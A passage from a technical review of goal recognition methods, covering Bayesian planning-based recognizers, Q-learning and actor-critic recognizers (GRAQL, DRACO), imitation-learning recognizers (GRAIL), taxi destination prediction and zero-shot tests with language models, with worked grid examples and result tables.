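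The theorems therefore limit what can be guaranteed more than they predict typical errors. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong behavioural model caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. People depart from the standard models in known ways, such as discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future and giving losses more weight than gains. Observers can build such findings into the model or try to learn the model from data, but Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will remove every error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of evidence.

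### Whose costs count?

Goal recognition also depends on assumptions about the actor's costs. Masters and Vered found that papers use "rational" to mean either fully optimal or merely sensitive to cost, and that recognizers usually evaluate the actor using the observer's cost model, not the actor's own. An actor that behaves optimally under its own costs can therefore appear irrational under the recognizer's model.

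Suppose the ground on the grid is muddy everywhere south of (0,2), so each step east or west there costs the walker 3. The recognizer doesn't know this and assumes every step costs 1. A walker heading for C can go straight through the mud at a cost of 12, or go two steps north, four steps east on dry ground and two steps south at a cost of 8. After the two steps north, the 2010 cost-difference method gives C a probability of 0.01, because this route to C is four steps longer than the straight one. If the method used the walker's own costs, it would give A 0.36 and B and C 0.32 each. More observation would help here, since the walker eventually turns south, but a recognizer that has to act early would already have dismissed the true goal.

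An actor that wants to hide its destination may also take a detour that is sensible by its own standards but looks irrational to the observer. A recognizer usually assumes that the actor shares its model, so it can infer the actor's goal by working out what its own goal would be if it acted the same way. This assumption is doubtful when a machine observes a person, and according to Masters and Vered the recognizer then needs a separate model of what the person believes. Their survey also found that new methods tend to start with the simplest assumptions, which later papers relax one or two at a time, often after someone has stated them explicitly.

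### Does a short list buy certainty?

Goal recognition assumes, before any behaviour is observed, that exactly one goal on the list is correct. Only because of this assumption does it seem to avoid the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. Abdelwahed and colleagues state the assumption explicitly.

On the grid, A's probability after two steps north depends on how many of the cells beyond A the designer lists as possible goals. With the cost-difference method, it drops from 0.63 to 0.39 if the designer adds one of these cells, and to 0.09 if the designer adds nine, from (0,5) to (0,13). With all nine, worst-case distinctiveness also grows from 4 to 12, because the routes to the last two candidates share their first twelve steps. If every cell on the infinite grid is a possible goal, the recognizer can't identify the goal until the walker stops.

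So the certainty is only as justified as the designer's reasons for leaving out the other goals. Those reasons may be strong at an airport, where passengers who have checked in nearly always go to a gate, but they are weaker in a kitchen or on an open field. An observer who assumes that a reward depends only on the state or changes rarely also needs good reasons for doing so, though a list of three goals excludes far more than either assumption. Masters and Vered list goals outside the known set as one of the problems left for future work.

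## Can a learned model take the place of the planner?

A planning-based recognizer needs a planning domain written by hand, and it usually has to run a planner while the actor is moving. Amado and colleagues removed both requirements in 2022 with goal recognition as reinforcement learning. Their recognizer learns to reach each listed goal in a simulator beforehand, and during recognition it only looks up what it learned.

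Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*, group this method with other recognizers that start without a model of the world. Some of these learn an approximate planning domain from logs or images and then plan with it. Others go straight from observations to a goal, usually with a neural network trained on many past runs whose goals are known. Of the 22 recognizers the survey compares, only the 2022 method and its extension to continuous worlds by Zihao Fang and colleagues use reinforcement learning. These two need no recorded runs, but they need unlimited access to a simulator.

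### One Q-function per goal

The 2022 method is called GRAQL, for Goal Recognition as Q-Learning. For each candidate goal, the designer sets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. An agent then explores the simulator using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps a table with one number for each state and action, all of them 0 at the start. Whenever it takes action a in state s, gets reward r and lands in s′, it moves the entry Q(s, a) part of the way towards

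r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions available in s′ and γ is 0.9. The agent begins by acting at random and gradually shifts to the action with the highest entry.

The table stays at 0 until the agent happens to reach the goal, and then the value spreads backwards. For destination A on the grid, four steps north of the start, the steps end up worth 72.9, 81, 90 and 100, in order. Amado and colleagues found that 500 training episodes worked about as well as 10,000 or 30,000. Whether the agent had reached the goal at least once often mattered more than the number of episodes.

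GRAQL uses ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards that the designer sets by hand. It doesn't infer rewards from anyone's behaviour or use demonstrations, although some later recognizers learn their policies from demonstrations. Amado and colleagues argue that a recognizer doesn't need to know why the actor prefers one action to another. In effect, GRAQL computes the Q-functions that a Bayesian recognizer would need, without anyone having to write down how the world works.

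### Scoring the observations

GRAQL has three ways to compare an observation sequence with a Q-function. The simplest, MaxUtil, adds up the Q-values of the observed actions:

MaxUtil(Q_g, O) = Σ Q_g(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Suppose the walker has taken two steps north from (0,0), a distant fence makes the grid finite, and training has converged. Destination B is at (4,4). The first step north leaves seven steps to B, so it is worth 100 × 0.9⁷ = 47.8. The second is worth 100 × 0.9⁶ = 53.1, which gives B a total score of 101. Destination C is at (4,0). The first step north is a detour for C, but it leaves five steps to go, so it is worth 100 × 0.9⁵ = 59.0. The second is worth 53.1, which gives C a total score of 112.

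MaxUtil therefore ranks C above B, although both steps lead away from C and lie on a shortest route to B. A Q-value measures how soon the actor can reach the goal after an action, so a nearby goal scores well even if the actor is walking away from it. The cost-difference method from 2010 avoids this error by subtracting the cost of a plan without the observations. Here, one could similarly subtract the Q-value of the best available action at each step, which gives 0 for A and B and −26 for C. MaxUtil is also higher for better explanations, but the paper's algorithm picks the goal with the smallest distance, so an implementation has to reverse the sign.

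The other two measures first turn each Q-function into a policy. One uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the goal's policy with an artificial policy that gives every observed action a probability of 1. The other, divergence point, finds the first observed action to which the goal's policy gives a probability of 0.1 or less. A later divergence point means the goal fits better.

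### Two formulas that need care

Amado and colleagues call the goal's policy a softmax, the usual name for the exponential formula of Boltzmann rationality. But the formula in the published paper only divides each Q-value by their sum:

π_g(a | s) = Q_g(s, a) / Σ Q_g(s, a′).

Amado and colleagues give the same formula in the preprint, so it isn't a typesetting error. The surrounding text also fits this formula. They warn that if all the Q-values were negative, the worst action would become the most likely, and they add a constant to prevent this. An exponential formula wouldn't need that constant.

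The two formulas give very different probabilities for the same step. For destination A, the first step north has a Q-value of 72.9 and the other three directions have 59.0. Division gives north a probability of 0.29, barely more than chance, while the exponential formula with β = 1 gives it a probability of almost 1. With division, no step on this grid gets a probability below 0.22, so no divergence point is found and all the goals tie.

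The KL formula is the same in both versions as well. For each observed action it adds π_g log(π_g / π_O), where π_O is the made-up policy. Since π_O is 1 for every observed action, the term reduces to

π_g log π_g.

This is 0 when π_g is 1 and approaches 0 as π_g approaches 0, so a goal that makes the observed action certain gets the same score as a goal that makes it impossible. The lowest value is at π_g = 0.37, so a recognizer that minimizes the total gives the best rank to goals that give each observed action about a 37% chance.

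On the grid, every probability is below 0.37, and the totals come out in a sensible order: −0.72 for A, −0.71 for B and −0.68 for C. With only two actions, the order can reverse. If the observed action has a probability of 0.6 under one goal and 0.4 under another, the terms are −0.31 and −0.37, so the second goal ranks higher even though the action is less likely under it. Reversing the divergence would make each term −log π_g. The smallest total would then belong to the goal with the highest action-by-action likelihood, the likelihood that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses.

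KL still did well in the experiments, perhaps because the probabilities mostly stayed in the range where the formula works, or because the code computed something other than the formula.

### Tests against a planner

Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL on a blocks puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi and SkGrid, a navigation grid. Each domain had ten problems, each with four candidate goals chosen to be close to one another. Each problem came in seven versions, for a total of 210. Five versions showed between 10% and 100% of the actor's steps, and two added noise by making the actor take two wasteful steps and then recover. The baseline was Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 recognizer.

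The table gives F-scores, which combine precision (the share of returned goals that are correct) and recall (the share of problems in which the recognizer returned the true goal).

| Domain | MaxUtil | KL | Divergence point | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, no noise | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Hanoi, no noise | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| SkGrid, no noise | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
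| Blocks, noisy | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Hanoi, noisy | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| SkGrid, noisy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The planner lost mainly because it returned several goals when it couldn't tell them apart. On Blocks with 10% of the steps visible (about one action), it returned an average of 3.6 of the four goals, and these included the true goal in nine problems out of ten. On the noisy grid problems, the planner beat all three learned measures.

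The learned recognizers also received the state in which the actor took each action, while the planner used only the actions. A single state in a blocks puzzle shows the result of everything the actor has done so far. This extra information doesn't explain the whole gap, since a version of MaxUtil that received only actions still beat the planner on Blocks and Hanoi on every measure except recall. But on SkGrid its precision was only 0.23. That version assumes the actor was in the most valuable state where the observed action is optimal, and on a grid every action is optimal in about half the states.

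Later tests show how much the results depend on training and on the actor. In *Goal Recognition via Variational Causality*, Wen and Amado (2025) repeated the design but collected training experience differently. Without noise, average precision on Blocks was 0.61 for MaxUtil and 0.60 for KL, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 in the original paper. Their own method replaces the plain division with exponentials and uses the training runs to estimate how strongly each action leads to each goal. It reached 0.98, but the estimates take a long time to build.

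Elhadad and colleagues used GRAQL with the KL measure as a baseline on a small grid. When the actor took shortest paths and 30% of its steps were visible, GRAQL's F-score was 1.00 with two candidate goals and 0.87 with six. When the actor habitually preferred one of several equally short routes, the score with two goals fell to between 0.3 and 0.5, about what guessing would give. Even with learned Q-functions, GRAQL still assumes that the actor behaves like the recognizer's model of it.

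### Neural networks for continuous worlds

A table of Q-values works only if states and actions are discrete, but a robot arm's joints can take any position and its motors can receive any command. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) replaces the tables with neural networks in a system called DRACO.

For each goal, DRACO trains two networks together. The actor network (unrelated to the observed agent) outputs a policy. The critic network estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and training uses these estimates to improve the policy. The reward is minus the distance between the goal and the point the action leads to, so the learner gets useful feedback before it reaches the goal.

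During recognition, DRACO draws an action from a goal's policy in each observed state and measures how far it is from the action the observed agent took. The average of these gaps is the goal's distance. Nageris and colleagues derive it from the Wasserstein distance, the amount of work needed to turn one distribution into another, which reduces to a simple difference when each distribution is represented by one action. Suppose the observed motor command is 0.5, the policy for one sphere produces 0.3 and the policy for another produces −0.4. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.9. Normalizing exp(−gap) over the two spheres gives the first a probability of 0.67 and the second 0.33.

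A second measure, the Z-score, divides the gap between the observed command and the policy's average command by the policy's standard deviation. It can favour a policy with a large standard deviation even when the observed command is more probable under another policy. Suppose the observed command is 0.5. If the first sphere's policy has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the command is 2 standard deviations away. If the second sphere's policy has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the command is 1.5 standard deviations away, so the Z-score favours the second sphere, although the command is more probable under the first policy. In the experiments, the Z-score did better after long training, when the policies' standard deviations had settled, while the Wasserstein measure did better with noise or with less than half of the observations.

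On a simulated robot arm with two, three or four target spheres, DRACO usually matched or beat GRAQL, which needed the space divided into small cells. Unlike GRAQL, DRACO improved as it saw more of the movement.

The results on a discrete grid were more mixed. All the recognizers scored perfectly once they had half the observations. With 10% of them, DRACO scored 1.00 on a layout with two goals, compared with 0.75 for GRAQL and 0.67 for the planner. On a layout with lava, the planner scored 0.87 and DRACO 0.60. However, the planner had a complete model of the grid, while DRACO worked from images.

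DRACO was also far more confident, with the top goal well ahead of the runner-up. In the two-goal layout, however, an optimal actor can take six of its nine steps before its goal becomes clear. Some of DRACO's confidence may therefore come from using reinforcement learning to produce both the recognizer's policies and the simulated actor's behaviour, since the two may have settled on the same choices among equally good routes.

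*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) presents a common benchmark with three to nine goals per problem. The table shows DRACO's accuracy when it was given the first part of each run.

| Environment | 30% seen | 50% seen | 70% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a point | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Parking a car | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
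| Maze with four rooms | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Maze with a central obstacle | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The mazes are harder early on, probably because routes to different goals share their first stretch.

### What the recognizer gives up

Learned recognizers answer quickly because they are trained in advance. Nageris and colleagues measured about 0.12 seconds per answer for DRACO, 0.1 for GRAQL and 2 for the planner. Training took DRACO 13.5 minutes on average and GRAQL more than 18 hours. GRAQL's tables also took up about 3,200 megabytes, compared with 8 for DRACO's networks. Counting training, DRACO would use less total computing time than the planner after roughly 430 recognitions with the same goals, and GRAQL after about 35,000. For an assistant that has to react while someone is moving, training may be worthwhile much sooner. But the planner in this comparison is slow, and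 the quickest approximation from 2009 answered in well under a second.

How much human effort learning saves depends on where the simulator comes from. In the 2022 tests, software generated the simulators from planning domains, so someone still had to write the model, although GRAQL had no access to it. Learning suits a robot arm better, because physics engines already simulate arms and nobody has to describe their movements as symbolic actions. A realistic simulator of a person in a kitchen could easily be harder to build than a planning domain.

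A planner can also accept a new goal immediately. GRAQL and DRACO must learn a new policy for it, which makes them slower when goals change, as *GRAML* (2025) notes. One remedy is to train a single goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input. The survey by Amado and colleagues adds that badly designed rewards can produce undesirable behaviour and that reinforcement learning often needs a lot of practice. The distance-based reward that helps DRACO encodes knowledge about the world, and straight-line distance would be a poor guide in a maze.

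Fast scoring is most valuable when there are many hypotheses. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) considers agents whose teams and goals are both unknown. Four agents, two teams and three possible goals per team give 126 combinations, and the number grows rapidly with more agents. The recognizer uses one learned policy to score the combinations and keeps a ranked list of them as the agents move. It assumes that the observer sees every state and action, which many planning-based recognizers don't require.

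### Language models without any training

A language model could do without both the simulator and the training if it had already learned enough about how people and machines pursue goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tested this in 2026 on 1,879 problems from four planning domains: a blocks puzzle, students on a campus, drivers delivering packages, and robots moving containers at a dock. The problems had about 14 candidate goals on average.

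The prompt contained the full planning domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. The model had to score each goal, with the scores adding up to 1, then name the top-scoring goal or goals and explain its reasoning. The team compared four models with a landmark recognizer, which looks for each goal's unavoidable actions. An answer counted as accurate if it included the true goal.

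| Actions seen | Landmark recognizer | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

GPT-OSS, a small model with downloadable weights, made good use of added evidence. Its lead with 10% of actions visible came partly from hedging, since it named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark recognizer named 1.3. The landmark recognizer led on the share of named goals that were correct, 39% to 28%. With every action visible, GPT-OSS led 94% to 89%.

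GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model when the team ran the tests, improved less as it saw more of the plan. Its accuracy fell when the share it saw rose from 10% to 30%, as the average number of goals it named dropped from 4.6 to 2.0. GPT-4o was no more accurate when given the whole plan than when given a tenth of it. On the dock problems, whose plans average 52 actions, its accuracy never rose above 36%. Qwen often returned nothing.

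The paper concludes that the models differ in their ability to integrate evidence. The amount of computation each model used is another likely reason for their different results. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that did little reasoning beforehand had to commit to its scores before working through the problem. The team chose this order to keep the explanation from influencing the scores, and leaves open whether the reverse order would help.

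Some mistakes probably came from the prompt, which didn't mention that the list of observed actions could have gaps. In one blocks problem, GPT-OSS gave every goal the same score because an action was impossible after the previous one, although the missing actions would have explained it. In another, Qwen responded that the sequence was impossible instead of answering. All four models also tended to neglect goals in the middle of the goal list.

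A language model replaces the planner but still needs a hand-written planning domain, while GRAQL and DRACO do not. The language models were also slower than the landmark recognizer. GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds per problem, and GPT-OSS took around two minutes on the team's own hardware. Language models may be more useful for proposing goals that nobody listed.

The tests also used familiar domains with their usual names. Earlier studies of planning found that language models do much worse when meaningless words replace the names of actions and objects. This change makes no difference to a planner or a landmark recognizer. The team lists the same test for goal recognition as future work.

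## Can the two methods be combined?

GRAQL and DRACO learn how a reinforcement learner would reach each goal, but an observed person may reach it differently. Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning can help because they learn from recordings of how people behave. Goal recognition can then use what they learn to infer a person's current goal.

### Learned road costs and unknown destinations

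Ziebart and colleagues tried this in 2008 with GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They split the records into trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. They treated each trip as a planning problem with a known goal, in which every road adds a penalty until the driver arrives. They assumed that drivers weigh road features the same way whatever the destination, so they could learn one set of penalties from all the trips together.

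To infer an unknown destination, they put these costs into Bayes' rule:

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Σ exp(−cost of a route from here) / Σ exp(−cost of a route from the start),

where each sum runs over the possible routes to that destination. The cost of the part already driven is the same for every destination, so it drops out.

Suppose a driver is going to either the airport or the stadium, and can take the motorway or side streets to each. The motorway costs 3 to the airport and the side streets cost 4. Both routes to the stadium take equally long, at a cost of 3, but the motorway route has turns that drivers dislike, which add 2. The driver takes the motorway. A recognizer that uses only travel time gives the airport a probability of 0.59. One that has learned the cost of the turns gives it 0.86, because few drivers would go to the stadium that way. If the prior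 makes the stadium three times as likely as the airport, as on a match day, the 0.86 drops to 0.67.

The same group ran a fuller test in a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). They added traffic reports, time of day and day of the week to the road features, and trained on 80% of the trips. They then predicted the destinations of 1,881 other trips, without a short list of places to choose from. The table gives the distance in kilometres between the predicted and true destinations. For the two rival methods, it shows the best version at each point.

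| Share of trip seen | Learned road costs | Predestination | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| 20% | 5.8 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| 60% | 4.7 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.7 | 6.4 |

The Markov model counts what earlier drivers did at each junction. Predestination, an earlier system by John Krumm and Eric Horvitz, assumes that drivers take fairly efficient routes to their destinations, as measured by travel time. Compared with Predestination, the learned costs reduced the error by 1 to 1.5 km early in the trip and by very little from 40% onwards. The figures for learned costs come from averaging the locations of all the likely destinations. When the model predicted only the single most probable destination, its error after 10% of the trip was 11.2 km. The average can indicate which side of town a taxi will end up on, but it may fall on a spot where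 nobody would stop.

These results are now old, and they came from taxi drivers, whose destinations are unusually hard to predict because they visit many more places than most people do. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes methods for learning route preferences on much larger road networks, with hundreds of millions of states, but it uses those preferences to recommend routes, not to predict where a driver is going.

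### A policy for each goal, learned from examples

GRAIL, the 2026 system by Elhadad and colleagues, stands for Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning. Its recognizer receives a set of recorded runs for each candidate goal and trains a separate policy on each set. There are three versions:

- Behavioural cloning learns to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. It needs no simulator.
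- GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy against a classifier.
- AIRL does the same and also learns a reward function.

When the recognizer sees part of a new run, it gives each goal the score

−(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²,

which is the average squared gap between the action that the goal's policy predicts in each observed state and the action the actor took, with a minus sign. The goal with the highest score wins. Nothing has to be planned or simulated at this stage.

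The person who nearly always walks to the grocery store through the park to the north is now setting off east. Suppose the grocery policy assigns probability 0.9 to north and 0.1 to east, while the work policy assigns equal probability to east and south. If an implementation writes each action as a list with a 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others, the step east scores −1.62 under the grocery policy and −0.50 under the work policy, so GRAIL selects work as the goal.

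The score isn't a probability, so it doesn't show how sure the recognizer should be, and it can't include a prior, such as the fact that the person doesn't work on Sundays. Squared gaps also work poorly when the actor has more than one habit. If somebody passes a table on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a policy that predicts one movement may learn the average, which leads into the table, so both real movements score badly.

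*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) avoids this by keeping several policies for each goal. The robot averages the probabilities that each goal's policies assign to the observed action, then updates its belief with Bayes' rule. With one policy for each side of the table, each movement would get a probability of one half. The robot also looks for states in which the goals' policies disagree most, because the person's next action is most informative there.

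### Where GRAIL gains and where it doesn't

Elhadad and colleagues ran their discrete tests in MiniGrid, a simulated 9-by-9 grid in which an agent turns and moves forward. They made ten runs per goal, trained on seven and tested on three, and used GRAQL as the baseline.

In the systematically biased condition, which copies the park example, the agent always went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. All three versions of GRAIL recognized the goal perfectly after seeing 20 to 40% of the run, while GRAQL did no better than chance. This is the largest gain in the paper, but the test is about as easy as it could be for a method that learns habits. The agent starts facing east, so it turns left for the first goal and moves forward for the second. Because the habit has no exceptions, the agent's first action reveals the goal to any recognizer that has seen the earlier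 runs.

The other two conditions are more informative. The agent took shortest paths in both, but in the one the paper calls suboptimal, it also kept turning round on the spot. The table gives average F-scores.

| Behaviour | Goals | Share seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Shortest paths | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
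| Shortest paths | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest paths | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Extra turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Extra turns | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Extra turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Extra turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

When the agent took shortest paths and there were two or four goals, GRAQL outperformed the imitation methods at every level of visibility. With six goals, GAIL scored slightly higher than GRAQL, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. When the agent made extra turns and there were six goals, GAIL's lead over GRAQL was larger than the uncertainty at every level of visibility. With two goals and little visible, GAIL and AIRL were barely better than guessing.

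The second domain, PandaReach, is a simulated robot arm that reaches for one of four targets. The recognizers were given only the first 2% of each movement. GRAIL learned from 150 recorded movements per target, and the baseline was DRACO. When the team added random noise to the arm's commands, cloning did best at every noise level, with F-scores up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO's. GAIL became more competitive as the noise grew, while AIRL and DRACO lagged behind. The result without noise is unclear, because Elhadad and colleagues say in their introduction that GRAIL matched or fell slightly short of the baseline, but in their results that every version of GRAIL beat it.

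Habits can't explain cloning's lead under random noise. The recorded movements came from an agent trained with one reinforcement learning algorithm, while DRACO trained its own policies with another, so the two may have learned different ways of reaching the same target. In every condition, GRAIL learned from the same agent it was tested on, an advantage the baselines never had. The experiments show that examples of an actor's behaviour are valuable, but not how GRAIL would do with examples from a different actor.

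For recognition, GRAIL keeps only the policy that AIRL trains and discards the reward function learned alongside it. In all 18 combinations of goals, visibility and behaviour in the two MiniGrid conditions above, AIRL scored slightly below GAIL, which learns no reward, and it took four times as long to train. The reward might be worth keeping if the world changed, for example if a road closed, because a reward carries over to new conditions better than a policy does. Elhadad and colleagues didn't test this, since their environments stayed fixed, and the reward from the basic form of AIRL might not carry over anyway.

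### Should the recognizer learn the bias or be told about it?

GRAIL needs no theory of why a person walks through the park. The alternative is to specify how people fall short of perfect planning and have the recognizer infer the rest. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an actor who plans a short way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Its recognizer can infer a goal even from a failed attempt, and it outperformed Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) infers both an actor's reward and a number for how much computation the actor puts into its choices.

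These models can be applied to goals for which no recordings exist, but each covers only the mistakes its designer thought of. A limited planner explains why somebody walks into a dead end, but not why they like parks, which should be modeled in the action costs.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn the demonstrator's whole way of planning from data, using a neural network that imitates a planner. This gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated a planner, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain. The paper recommends combining data with known human biases.

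*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) takes this route in a shared-control system, where a person steers and software helps. Its model assumes that people push roughly towards their goal, with larger angles of error less likely. The system learns only the model's parameters, from 1,968 cursor movements whose goals were known. On 194 further movements, it picked the right goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% after half. People rarely have a reason to take a detour when moving a cursor across an open screen, so a simple model works well there, but it would fail for the walker in the park.

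### Actors the recognizer has never seen

GRAIL's policies describe the people who supplied the examples. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a recognizer can handle new people without further training. Theory of mind is the ability to explain behaviour by what somebody believes and wants.

They simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat or study. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. For each trip, the pedestrian picks a kind of activity, then a place for it that they believe is open, and takes a nearly shortest path there. The pedestrians all travel in much the same way but differ in where they like to go, whereas the habit in GRAIL's example concerned the route.

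The neural network receives ten of a walker's earlier trips, the walker's five most recent trips, and the current path so far. It estimates the walker's preferences from the earlier trips, and the walker's beliefs by comparing those trips with the recent ones. For example, a walker who used to visit a café often and has stopped going may think it has closed. The last stage predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current path, without direct access to the earlier trips.

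The network trained on 2,040 trips by 15 walkers. The table shows how often its first choice was right for those walkers and for 15 new ones with different preferences. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Method | Known walkers, half the path | New walkers, half the path | Known walkers, 90% of the path | New walkers, 90% of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with preferences and beliefs | 36.3% | 36.1% | 58.5% | 60.4% |
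| Network that sees only the current path | 28.0% | 26.5% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| Most frequent past destination | 12.3% | 15.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Bayesian planning model | 34.8% | 40.4% | 67.7% | 71.3% |

Some of the network's accuracy seems to depend on the walkers it trained on. At half the path, it was 1.5 points ahead of the Bayesian planning model for known walkers but 4.3 points behind for new ones. With the whole path visible, its accuracy was about the same for both groups, at 55.6% for known walkers and 56.9% for new ones. However, the new walkers were probably easier to predict, since the two methods in the bottom rows, which don't learn from the training walkers' trips, both did better on them.

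The Bayesian model combines the walker's past destinations with a Boltzmann model of each step. It assumes that walkers take nearly shortest paths, which is how the simulator moves them. Given the whole path, it was right 93% of the time for known walkers. A hand-written model that fits the actor is hard to outperform, but this one's advantage would shrink with real pedestrians, who don't follow a formula.

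Explicit estimates of a walker's preferences and beliefs let researchers change them and see how the predictions change. When Doering and colleagues replaced a walker's estimated preferences with those of somebody looking for food, the predictions shifted towards places to eat. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only about 2 percentage points, so the network makes little use of beliefs. The explicit estimates also don't reliably improve accuracy. In a separate comparison over five training runs, a network with the same training labels but without the restriction on its last stage was right 25.3% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the restricted network.

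### What the combination costs

The designer now needs recorded behaviour labelled with what each person was trying to do. Labelling taxi trips takes almost no work, because a trip ends at its destination. In a kitchen, somebody has to note whether the person was making tea or soup, including when they gave up halfway. GRAIL needed only seven examples per goal on the small grid, but those came from a simulated agent that behaved the same way every time. Doering and colleagues also trained on each walker's true preferences and beliefs, which nobody can record outside a simulation. They suggest using stand-ins, such as whether a commuter changes route after hearing that a line has closed. Like Elhadad and colleagues, they warn that systems that learn people's habits to infer their intentions could be used for surveillance.

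The computing requirements are small by comparison. On the grid, cloning took about 5 seconds per goal and AIRL about 240, while GRAQL took 300. Cloning also needs no simulator, which removes the largest practical obstacle to using learned recognizers in homes and streets.

A recognizer trained by imitation still needs a list of goals. GRAIL chose among at most six goals on the grid and four with the arm, and each additional goal needs its own examples and its own policy. The pedestrian network has one output for each of its 24 places, so adding a place means changing the network. The taxi model is more flexible. It learned what drivers care about instead of what they did on the way to each place, so its road costs apply to any destination on the map, including one that no driver in the data visited.

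## Can a recognizer take on new goals without being retrained?

GRAQL, DRACO and GRAIL need a new policy for every new goal, but the taxi model does not. Elhadad and colleagues leave transferring GRAIL's policies to new goals for future work.

A goal can be new to a recognizer in two ways. In an example from *GRAML*, by Matan Shamir and Reuth Mirsky, a service robot works out which dish from a recipe book somebody is making. If somebody adds a recipe, the robot has one more known goal to consider, whereas a dish the cook improvises isn't in the book. Several recent recognizers are designed to handle goals added this way, but none of them would recognize the improvised dish.

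### Goals that arrive late

Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2024), in *ODGR*, defined the problem of online dynamic goal recognition, in which the recognizer gets its inputs at different times:

1. The domain arrives first, as a set of states and actions. The recognizer prepares without knowing which goals it will have to tell apart.
2. A list of candidate goals arrives, and the recognizer adapts to it.
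3. Observation sequences arrive, and the recognizer names a goal from the current list for each one.

The domain stays the same. A new list of goals can arrive at any time and replaces the old one, whether or not they overlap. Any number of observation sequences can follow each list. The definition sets no time limits. Hours of computation may be acceptable in the learning phase, which happens once, but adaptation happens again with every new list, and inference has to keep up with the actor.

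Recognizers differ in when they do most of their work:

| Recognizer | Before the goals arrive | When a list arrives | When observations arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-based | A person writes the planning domain | Nothing | Planner calls for each goal |
| GRAQL and DRACO | Nothing | Training for each goal | Quick scoring |
| GRAML | Training on practice goals | One or more example runs for each goal | Comparison with the examples |
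| Goal-conditioned policy | Training on many goals | Nothing, or brief extra training | Quick scoring |

The learned recognizers are meant to accept new goals immediately, as the planner can, but in worlds for which nobody has written a planning domain. Some recognizers for moving agents avoid both training and repeated planning by comparing the observed path with reference paths to each goal, so a new goal needs only new reference paths. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) presents a recognizer that needs no training dataset.

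### Combining Q-functions

The 2024 paper also introduced GATLing, a recognizer tested in a simple grid-navigation domain. In the learning phase, GATLing learns a Q-function for each of several base goals that the designer picks. When it receives a list of candidate goals, it combines these Q-functions into an estimate for each new goal instead of learning that goal from scratch.

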